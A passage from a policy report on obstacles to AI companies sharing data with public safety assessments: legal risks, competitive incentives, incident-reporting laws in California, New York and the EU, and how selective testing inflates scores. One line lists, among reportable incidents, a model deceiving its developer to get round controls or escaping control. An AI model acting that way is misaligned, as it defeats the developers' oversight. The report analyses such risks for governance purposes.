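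The bill would help public assessments only a little. It would change only antitrust law, and the six risks it covers do not include ordinary fraud or fake intimate images. It also takes its definition of who may share from a 2015 cybersecurity law that leaves out foreign governments, so an exchange that included the UK AI Security Institute might not qualify.

### Lawsuits and enforcement

In US civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. This gives companies a reason not to write candid accounts of what went wrong, which a plaintiff's lawyer would want, although it doesn't forbid them to share anything. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) makes this central to his explanation of why companies have not contributed incident data as he hoped when he founded the AI Incident Database. In March 2026, a jury found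 Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits pending.

Sharing adds less to this risk than it may seem, because a plaintiff can demand an existing incident file whether or not the company has shared it. But a summary written for the assessment body would be a new document that plaintiffs could also demand, and they could learn from the published report that the underlying file exists. If the file contains advice from the company's lawyers, sharing it can also end the legal protection for that advice.

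The body should therefore ask for facts the company already records, and never for its lawyers' opinions. Totals are safer to share than case histories because they are hard to link to one person's injury, though they may help prove that the company knew about a problem. McGregor notes that many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws without calling them incidents. A request can use those terms so that the company can answer without labeling any event a harm.

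McGregor also advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. A company that follows this advice may make its products safer while keeping less documentation of incidents. An assessment body that sees few incident reports should ask about the engineering changes too.

The risk of enforcement can also discourage sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. An assessment body can agree to tell a company when a court or regulator demands its data, so that the company can object, but only legislation can grant immunity. In aviation, for example, US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

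### Public-records requests

Freedom of information laws let people request records from public bodies, so a journalist or a rival might obtain what a company gave to an official. The company breaks no law by sharing the data, but the official may be unable to keep it secret. The risk applies to any record a public body holds, including email attachments and, in Britain, what the AI Security Institute receives in its secretariat work. British public universities are subject to the same law, so an academic author's university email may be too.

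Freedom of information laws exempt some confidential business information from disclosure. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that the US exemption covers information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. The UK law exempts information that an authority received in confidence, if releasing it would give the company grounds to sue. Officials cannot promise more secrecy than the law allows, even in a contract.

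To use these exemptions, the company should mark the confidential passages, give its reasons and name a date after which those reasons no longer apply. Officials can agree to consult the company before they release anything. It is often simpler to keep the detailed data with a trusted intermediary outside government and give officials only publishable findings. The United Nations can better protect confidential data because a 1946 convention makes its documents inviolable and national records laws do not apply to them. Panel members should avoid keeping copies on their university or ministry systems, where that protection may be less certain.

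### Export controls and national security

Export controls depend on who reads the data as well as what the data contain. US rules restrict the transfer of certain technology to other countries. If someone in the United States shows controlled technical information to a foreign national there, the rules generally treat that as an export to the person's home country. A company that breaks the rules can face criminal penalties. An international panel cannot avoid the problem by changing its members, because its membership is meant to be global.

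Export controls mainly cover know-how, such as technical details that would help someone build a controlled product. Their scope can also change quickly. According to Just Security, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026 over concerns about the models' capabilities. Separately, US national security law classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private company produced it, and only people with clearance may see it. A record of a chatbot's answers to questions about such weapons could fall under that rule.

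Scores and counts usually cause no difficulty. If a report states that a model completed seven of the ten stages of a simulated cyberattack, readers do not learn how to carry one out. US export rules also exclude published information and material that an author sends to co-authors, editors or reviewers for publication. A lawyer would need to confirm that a government-backed report qualifies for this exclusion.

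That exclusion conflicts with the advice on trade secrets, because material that must stay secret is not intended for publication. A company should therefore divide its submission into findings for release, which everyone on the panel may read, and confidential technical material, which its export lawyers check line by line. The company can put the lawyers' conclusion in a short written statement. If the body still needs the restricted material, the company can apply for a licence or let a national institute with cleared staff examine the material and report a finding to the body.

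### Securities law

This obstacle has grown as AI developers have gone public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, another AI developer, had raised in June. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were already public.

US law restricts trading on important information that the public does not have. Regulation FD also bars listed companies from giving such information only to investment professionals, or to shareholders who seem likely to trade on it. The rule does not normally cover disclosure to a scientific panel, but a panel member might own shares or advise a fund. It exempts disclosure to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so a confidentiality agreement solves most of the problem. Recipients should also promise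 not to trade in the company's shares until the information is public.

Recent user numbers and test failures that could delay a launch are the data most likely to move a share price. A count of accounts banned a year ago rarely matters to investors. A company can wait to share user numbers until it has published its quarterly results. It should define an active user the same way in those results and in the data it shares, or explain the difference, because shareholders may sue if the two figures seem to conflict.

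### Does the law prevent sharing?

Few of these rules forbid sharing the data an assessment body most needs. The firm prohibitions are on sharing readable personal conversations without a legal ground, other people's confidential information, and controlled or classified technical details, and on exchanges between rivals that restrict competition. Sharing a company's own test scores, misuse totals and release dates mostly creates legal risks that the company can weigh against the benefits.

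Companies have argued the opposite most forcefully about competition law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption were asking for barriers against competitors.

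The events of that month give some support to the suspicion that companies can cite "legal reasons" when they are unwilling to share. OpenAI's policy chief said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Woodward offered a meeting to any leading AI company with a concern and said that none had asked for one. By October, companies had approached both Congress and regulators, according to Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, warned in 2025 that monopolists may also use privacy as a pretext for keeping data to themselves, according to Vasant's (2025) *US DOJ's Slater warns against regulating AI, says antitrust is better tool*.

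The companies reply that a legal risk can stop sharing as effectively as a ban. An article in Just Security makes this argument. In-house lawyers cannot easily approve a conversation between researchers when its legality depends on the details, and the agencies' reassurances do not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust worries had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. This testimony is specific and plausible, but it comes from the industry's own association. The Just Security article was written by people who helped develop the Senate bill, and it accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

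The antitrust debate is mostly about rivals who talk to each other or slow down together, so even if a company is right about antitrust, that is a poor excuse for refusing a separate request from an assessment body. The body can test a legal objection by offering a version of the request that avoids it. If a company cites privacy when asked for conversations, the body can ask for a count instead. If the company then cites trade secrets, the body can ask for a range. A company may have several real concerns, but one that finds a new objection to every version probably does not want to share.

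### One request to three companies

Suppose an assessment body wants to know how often AI companies ban accounts for writing malware. It asks three companies for figures for April to June 2026, with the same definitions for all. An independent research institute outside government collects the answers, which are:

| Company | Accounts banned | Active accounts | Bans per 10,000 active accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
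| A | 300 | 300,000 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 600,000 | 1.5 |
| C | 10 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Combined | 400 | 1,000,000 | 4 |

Each company's confidentiality agreement with the institute lists the findings the report may publish. The companies describe their detection systems in general terms but withhold the exact rules, which would also help offenders. Company B's contracts with some business customers bar it from using their records even for statistics, so it leaves those accounts out of both columns and says so.

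To protect privacy, the companies count the accounts on their own systems and send only quarterly worldwide totals. No conversations or account names leave the company. If the body later asks for a breakdown by country, the companies will merge countries with very few bans.

Competition law needs the most care. The companies do not discuss the request with each other, and the institute never shows one company another's figures. If it published the total of 400 bans, company A could subtract its own 300 and learn that B and C together made the other 100. Company B could subtract its own 90 and, knowing that C is small, estimate A's figure closely. The data would also fail two of the old health care tests, because there are only three contributors and A accounts for 75% of the bans. Those tests were for data on prices and costs, and old ban counts reveal much less about how a company competes.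 The institute still waits three months and publishes only a range, such as 3 to 5 bans per 10,000 active accounts.

The range doesn't show that A's rate is ten times C's. To show this difference, the institute can ask each company separately whether it will publish its own rate. The report can then print the three rates beside a description of how each company looks for malware, since A's rate may be higher only because its detector is better.

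The risk of lawsuits is smaller because the companies report bans under their existing rules and do not state whether anyone suffered harm. A plaintiff might still use A's figure to argue that A knew about the misuse, and A has to decide whether to accept that risk. The institute keeps the company figures on its own systems and sends the government secretariat only the text for publication, to protect the figures from public-records requests.

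Each company also removes any malware samples and prompts, and its export lawyers confirm in writing that the remaining figures contain no controlled technology. Panel members from every country can then read them. The active-account numbers could interest investors, so the listed companies send them after publishing their quarterly results, and everyone who sees them agrees not to trade those companies' shares until the numbers are public.

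If company C withdraws at this point, the institute should drop the combined figure. With only two companies left, each could use even a rounded result to estimate the other's figure.

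## Competitive obstacles and what makes companies share

A company may refuse a request for commercial reasons even after its lawyers have approved it. Some data would reveal its methods or customers to rivals, although an assessment body can often avoid this problem by asking for totals or ranges. A harder problem is that a company that reports its failures may look worse than a competitor that does not.

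*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a proposal whose authors include Google DeepMind staff, lists four reasons for developers to withhold information: intellectual property, reputation, legal liability, and the lack of assurance that competitors will report too. The lack of assurance increases the risk to reputation, because customers who read about one company's failures can move to a competitor whose failures they have not heard about.

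### Why a company that reports alone loses

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, that sell similar chatbots. Each has found that its chatbot sometimes helps people write malware, and an assessment body asks each how often this happens. The following amounts are invented, in millions of dollars a year:

- A report costs the company that makes it 2, counting staff time and whatever its rival learns.
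- Each report makes customers trust chatbots more, which is worth 3 to both companies, whoever made the report.
- If only one company reports, it looks like the riskier choice, and business worth 6 moves to the other.

If Alder alone reports, it gains 3 from the extra trust but loses 2 and 6, for a net loss of 5. Birch gains 3 and 6, a total of 9, without reporting.

| | Birch reports | Birch stays silent |
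|---|---|---|
| **Alder reports** | Alder 4, Birch 4 | Alder −5, Birch 9 |
| **Alder stays silent** | Alder 9, Birch −5 | Alder 0, Birch 0 |

Alder does better by not reporting, whatever Birch does. It gets 9 instead of 4 if Birch reports, and 0 instead of −5 if Birch doesn't. Birch is in the same position, so neither reports and each gets 0, although each would have got 4 if both had reported. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

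A law could require both companies to report and fine a company 6 for staying silent. Alder would then get 3 by staying silent if Birch reports and −6 if Birch doesn't, and reporting is better in both cases. Any fine above 5 makes reporting the better choice, because reporting has a net cost of 5 (2 plus 6, minus 3). If the authorities catch only half of the companies that stay silent, the fine has to be above 10. The law also has to bind both companies, because if it binds only Alder, Alder reports and gets −5 while Birch stays silent and gets 9.

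The result depends on the numbers. If a candid company lost only 0.5 in business, it would gain by reporting even when the other company did not. This may be true of a company that sells to banks, whose risk managers might prefer a supplier that admits failures. Customers may also take silence as a bad sign, which would make silence less profitable. If reports did nothing for customers' trust, a duty to report would leave both companies worse off by 2, and the only argument for it would be the benefit to the public.

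There is some evidence that fear of rivals affects AI companies' safety decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approach certain dangers, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This does not show how much fear of rivals affects sharing, because pausing would hurt a company far more than answering questions would.

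A company in Alder's position also has a reason to want a law that binds everyone. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory safety requirements on frontier AI companies, including independent assessments. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and* also points to a less flattering motive, since rich companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than poorer rivals.

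### How far voluntary sharing has gone

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about risks with governments and other companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two authors independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

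The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The scores for sharing information were much more uneven:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
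| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that met the government indicator. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. This access is valuable, but it does not by itself give officials usage or incident records.

A score of zero means only that the team found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have briefed officials without announcing it. A company could also raise its score by publishing more about what it already did. The count of two companies out of 16 is therefore a minimum, and it is also old.

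The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself earned most of the points for sharing information on risks, and the members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write public documents. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the members' reciprocal exchange of information makes them more open.

The AI Safety Index covers a later period. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area, and the institute averaged their grades. For information sharing, the grades were:

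| Company | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | No |
| xAI | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D− | No |
| Mistral | D− | No |

The survey covered topics that companies often leave out of public documents, such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing and the internal use of models. xAI had answered earlier surveys but stopped this year. The Foundation Model Transparency Index lost participants too, so an assessment body can't assume a company that helped with its last report will help with the next.

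The grades measure more than data sharing. The ten indicators behind them include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, what position it takes on AI laws, and whether it answered the survey. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify what companies told it.

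Both studies found large differences between companies, though neither measured what companies share with public assessments. If an assessment relies on voluntary sharing, its writers will probably learn most about a few leading developers and very little about the others. They may then describe the whole industry based on its more open companies.

### Inducements short of a legal duty

An assessment body cannot fine companies, but it can change some of the other numbers in the example. Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information on risks and safeguards receive what others contribute. This suits an exchange between companies better than a public assessment, because companies that contributed nothing can still read the published report. The body could privately show each contributor how its results compare with the combined figure, as long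 as there are enough contributors to satisfy competition law.

Simultaneous release deals with the fear of going first. The body asks each company separately to promise to report if the other does. If Alder and Birch both promise, both reports come out on the same day and each company gets 4. If Birch refuses, the body publishes nothing and Alder gets 0, which is no worse than if Alder had refused. Alder therefore risks nothing by promising, as long as it waits for Birch's answer before spending money on a report.

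The difficulty grows with the number of companies. If all nine companies in the AI Safety Index had to agree before a release, the four that ignored the survey could have blocked it. If only five had to agree, the release could go ahead, but the other four would still benefit from not disclosing. The body can reduce that benefit by naming the companies that declined.

Aggregation also protects a candid company from losing customers. If the body publishes only a combined failure rate, customers cannot tell whether Alder or Birch did worse. Kolt and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting for the same reason, but warn that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it ran. However, a combined rate puts less pressure on a company with a poor record to improve.

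Companies could also bind themselves to share. In a scheme that Kolt and colleagues describe, each company pays a deposit when it joins and gets it back in stages as long as it takes part in good faith. In the example, a deposit above 5 would have the same effect as the fine. But somebody would still have to judge good faith, and the companies least willing to share would have little reason to pay the deposit.

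Kolt and colleagues also propose that legislators create safe harbours, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. These reduce the legal risk of reporting but don't prevent the loss of customers, so they work best alongside another inducement. A safe harbour should protect a company from liability for sharing a record, but not for the harm the record describes. Otherwise a company could escape a lawsuit by reporting its own misconduct.

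Experience in banking suggests that voluntary methods can bring in most of a market but not all of it. In New Zealand, a trade association persuaded about 70% of the market to join open banking, a system for sharing account data. The rest joined only after the government intervened, according to Gavin Starks, a data-sharing specialist whose remarks appear in the National Academy of Sciences' *Data from the Private Sector* (2024).

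### What the law already makes companies report

California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most advanced models to report some information. Illinois has passed a similar law. The table covers reports of serious incidents, where the rules differ most.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yearly anonymised totals |
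| New York's RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours | Yearly reports from a new oversight office |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No regular publication of incident reports |

#### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

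An assessment body can cite all of this, but it may struggle to compare companies. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, and two companies can use different tests and thresholds. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they remove, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The assessment body can use these descriptions to ask for specific passages under a confidentiality agreement.

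Some of the most useful information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The law requiring the summaries lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it has no such provision for the summaries themselves. It never mentions foreign or international bodies.

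Incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests, but some information from them will become public. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. This could go straight into a public assessment, although it may not contain much. A reportable incident is one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
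- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A scam that took $5,000 from each of 10,000 people would cause $50 million in losses, far short of the threshold. A break-in by an AI agent that injured nobody would also fall far short in many cases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, points out that such break-ins have become a documented concern since the law passed. In November 2026 an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wanted developers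 to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, a figure an assessment body would otherwise have to request.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. In the example, a fine of 1 would not change Alder's decision, though bad publicity from a lawsuit might. The law also penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A statement published under this law therefore carries a legal risk that an informal survey answer may not.

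#### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that they occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

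A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish a report every year. That report is the most promising part of the law for a public assessment, because the office can describe patterns across companies without releasing their files. Companies can keep trade secrets out of what they publish, and the state's freedom of information law lets agencies withhold commercial records whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. An assessment body could ask the office early to include the number of companies covered and the definition used for each count, so readers can compare reports from different years.

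#### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's rules cover more company records. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training data, and most must keep technical documentation that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health and breaches of fundamental rights, so it covers many events that California's leaves out.

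The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each such model, normally before release. They must also send a first report on an incident within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company that does not sign must still obey the act. From August 2026 the Commission can fine providers up to the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, which could outweigh what they gain by withholding information.

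Most of what the AI Office receives stays confidential. Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable agreements, but a scientific panel is not a regulator. Signatories publish shortened versions of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

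The act does give one group of scientists a way to get the data. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission on general-purpose models, and if the panel makes a well-founded request, the Commission can demand information from a provider on its behalf. The experts have to keep what they learn confidential, but an international assessment could ask the Commission to publish a non-confidential version of the panel's conclusions, which would rest on evidence that the companies could not withhold.

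#### Asking for copies of what companies have filed

The confidentiality rules in California and the EU restrict what officials may do with a company's reports, but they generally do not stop the company from sharing them itself. An assessment body can therefore ask each developer for the incident reports and risk summaries it has already filed, with sensitive passages removed. Because these documents already exist, the company cannot plausibly object that preparing the information would take too long. It can still refuse, but it must then explain why scientists bound by a confidentiality agreement should not see what officials have seen.

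### Britain's missing powers

The UK relies on voluntary cooperation, which matters beyond Britain because its AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent verification of companies' safety claims and statutory powers of access to models. The committee praised the institute's work but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure of incidents or access to new models before release. The institute also cannot ensure that any action follows when its assessment of a model differs from the company's.

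A House of Commons select committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. It recommended a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to require independent checks, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Companies would have to report near misses as well as incidents. In September, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already called for a single AI regulator.

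These are recommendations, and ministers have so far preferred persuasion to legislation. The government called for an international agreement under which developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, a statement 10 Downing Street published on 1 December 2026. If Parliament does legislate, it should decide at the same time whether the regulator may pass anonymised findings to scientific assessments. Without such a provision, data reported under a new duty could be as inaccessible to the assessments' writers as California's internal-use summaries are.

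### Voluntary sharing or legal duties?

The best argument for voluntary sharing is that it already gives British officials access that many governments lack. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. The institute obtained this access without waiting for a law, whereas SB 53's yearly incident reports start 15 months after the law's signing.

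Voluntary sharing may also be more candid. An engineer who trusts the assessors can mention a strange result that fits no legal category, while a company filing a compulsory report has reason to let its lawyers cut it to what the law requires. Kolt and colleagues raise the more serious problem that a duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, leaving some failures undiscovered and unreported.

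These advantages depend on companies being willing to share, and the companies that most need scrutiny may not be. Trust built with Anthropic or OpenAI produces no data from a developer that ignores the request. Goodwill can also end without notice, as xAI's missing survey shows. Narayan also said that binding rules could follow if the British arrangement stopped protecting the public, so it is not purely voluntary, and companies that cooperate now may be doing so partly to avoid a law.

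The case for requiring companies to share data is therefore strongest for basic facts that they can all report in the same way, such as serious incidents, the number of safety tests run on each model and how many the model failed. Such a requirement might deter companies from running tests, but a law can address this by requiring certain tests as well as their results. Explanations, early warnings and findings that are only partly understood are better left to voluntary exchange, since a legal definition would probably fail to cover them. Companies would also have less to lose by discussing their failures once their competitors had to report the same basic figures.

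## How shared data comes to favour the company that supplies it

Company data can make a product look better than it is even when every figure is correct. Before anyone outside sees a result, the company decides what to study, which test to run, how often to repeat it, which result to keep, when to release it and how to describe it. It may make each choice in its own favour, sometimes without noticing. A duty to disclose doesn't remove all of these choices. California's SB 53, for example, lets the developer choose the tests.

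*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, sorts such choices into four types: influencing what research people do, controlling who sees the results, shaping how much others trust them, and avoiding any acknowledgement of a risk. The second type includes control inside the company, so the employee who answers an assessment body's request may not know about the worst result. Ezell and Bucknall drew these categories from the history of tobacco, drug and chemical companies. They are useful as a list of practices to look for, but they aren't evidence of how often AI developers engage in any of them.

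### What the company studies

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for topics that AI companies neglect. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half an OpenAI paper.

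Counted this way, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) dealt with a high-risk area, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%). The companies produced eight papers on misinformation and the universities 53. The companies produced almost as many papers as the universities on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors (24 and 28). One possible reason is that customers notice inaccurate answers, so a company gains by studying and fixing them. Six company papers and 16 university papers concerned behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

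This is fairly weak evidence of commercial bias. Universities don't have commercial chatbots to protect, and they neglected the same areas almost as much, perhaps because they lacked the data. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the influence of people who worry most about existential risk, but counting papers can't separate these two influences or reveal research that companies don't publish. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, 16% against 12%.

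The companies' choice of topics still matters to a public assessment, because other researchers rely heavily on their work. The company papers received 119,845 citations and the academic papers received 78,858, although there were more than twice as many academic papers. Someone writing a synthesis will find much more research on how to train and test a model before release than on what happens to people who regularly confide in one.

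### Which test it runs

A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and handles its answers. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the organisation behind one of the benchmarks OpenAI cited, published two results for the model. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI used the higher score to declare that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun.

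Both scores are genuine. The lower one is closer to what the model can do with little help, and the higher one to what a skilled user with good software can get out of it. At a product launch, the company gains from the higher score. When the test measures whether a model could plan a cyberattack, the company gains from a lower score, and so from giving the model basic software, few attempts and little time. A company could therefore submit an impressive score for mathematics and a reassuring one for hacking without falsifying any figures, even though much of the contrast came from how much help the model had in each test.

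Readers could see the difference in the GPT-6 Astra case because an outside organisation ran the test both ways and published both results on launch day. A company's internal tests usually have no second result for comparison.

### How often it repeats the test

Scores vary by chance, so a company can repeat a test until it gets a good result. Suppose a chatbot has a 50% chance of passing a safety test each time. If staff rerun the test once after a failure, the chance of recording a pass rises to 75%, and allowing a second rerun raises it to 87.5%. Staff may do this in good faith, because an unexpected failure looks like a mistake worth checking, while few people recheck a pass.

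The effect on numerical scores can also be calculated. Suppose a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests. The company tests it on 100 requests picked at random, and the score comes out somewhat above or below 80% depending on which requests it picked. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, which is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The company runs ten such tests, with fresh requests each time, and reports the best score.

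If the errors in the ten scores follow the bell curve, each error has a chance Φ(x) of being below x standard errors. The largest error is below x only if all ten are, and the chance of that is Φ(x)^10. This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, which happens at x = 1.50, so half the time the best score overstates the truth by more than 1.50 standard errors.

The average is slightly higher than this midpoint, because the best of ten is sometimes very high and almost never very low. Any of the ten tests can be the best one, and when it is, the other nine have to fall below it. With φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x, the average is therefore

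∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)^9 dx ≈ 1.54

The integral runs over all values of x and needs a computer. In the example, 1.54 standard errors is about 6 percentage points, so the company will on average report that its model refuses 86% of dangerous requests. The share that gets through appears to fall from 20% to 14%, although the model has not changed.

When a company reports only its best result, the first few extra tests add most of the bias. The best of two tests overstates the true score by 0.56 standard errors on average, and the best of 27 by about 2.0. Because the tests themselves are sound, the average of all ten would have been unbiased, with a standard error of only about 1.3 points.

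The figure of 1.54 applies only if the ten errors are independent. If the company used the same 100 requests every time, an easy set would raise all ten scores together, and choosing the highest would overstate the result by less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the overstatement is 1.54 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 1.09 standard errors.

Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, and this correlation reduces how much a company can raise its score by testing many variants and publishing the best result. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead must be to count as evidence of a better model when the company may have picked the best of several hidden variants. In their scenarios, picking from 27 related variants raises that threshold by as much as picking from 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders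 know neither the number of variants nor how alike they are, so they can't tell how much to subtract from the published score.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence that AI companies select results in this way comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them that aren't ties.

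Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined several datasets covering 2 million of these contests, 243 models and 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested many variants privately and then published the score of only one. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had 16 more from Meta. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

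They could not see the private scores, so they tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that keeps the best of several scores exploits that noise. If the margins, roughly ±21 points, are the usual 95% ranges, the standard error is about 11 points. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 16 points higher on average than a single copy, with no improvement in the model.

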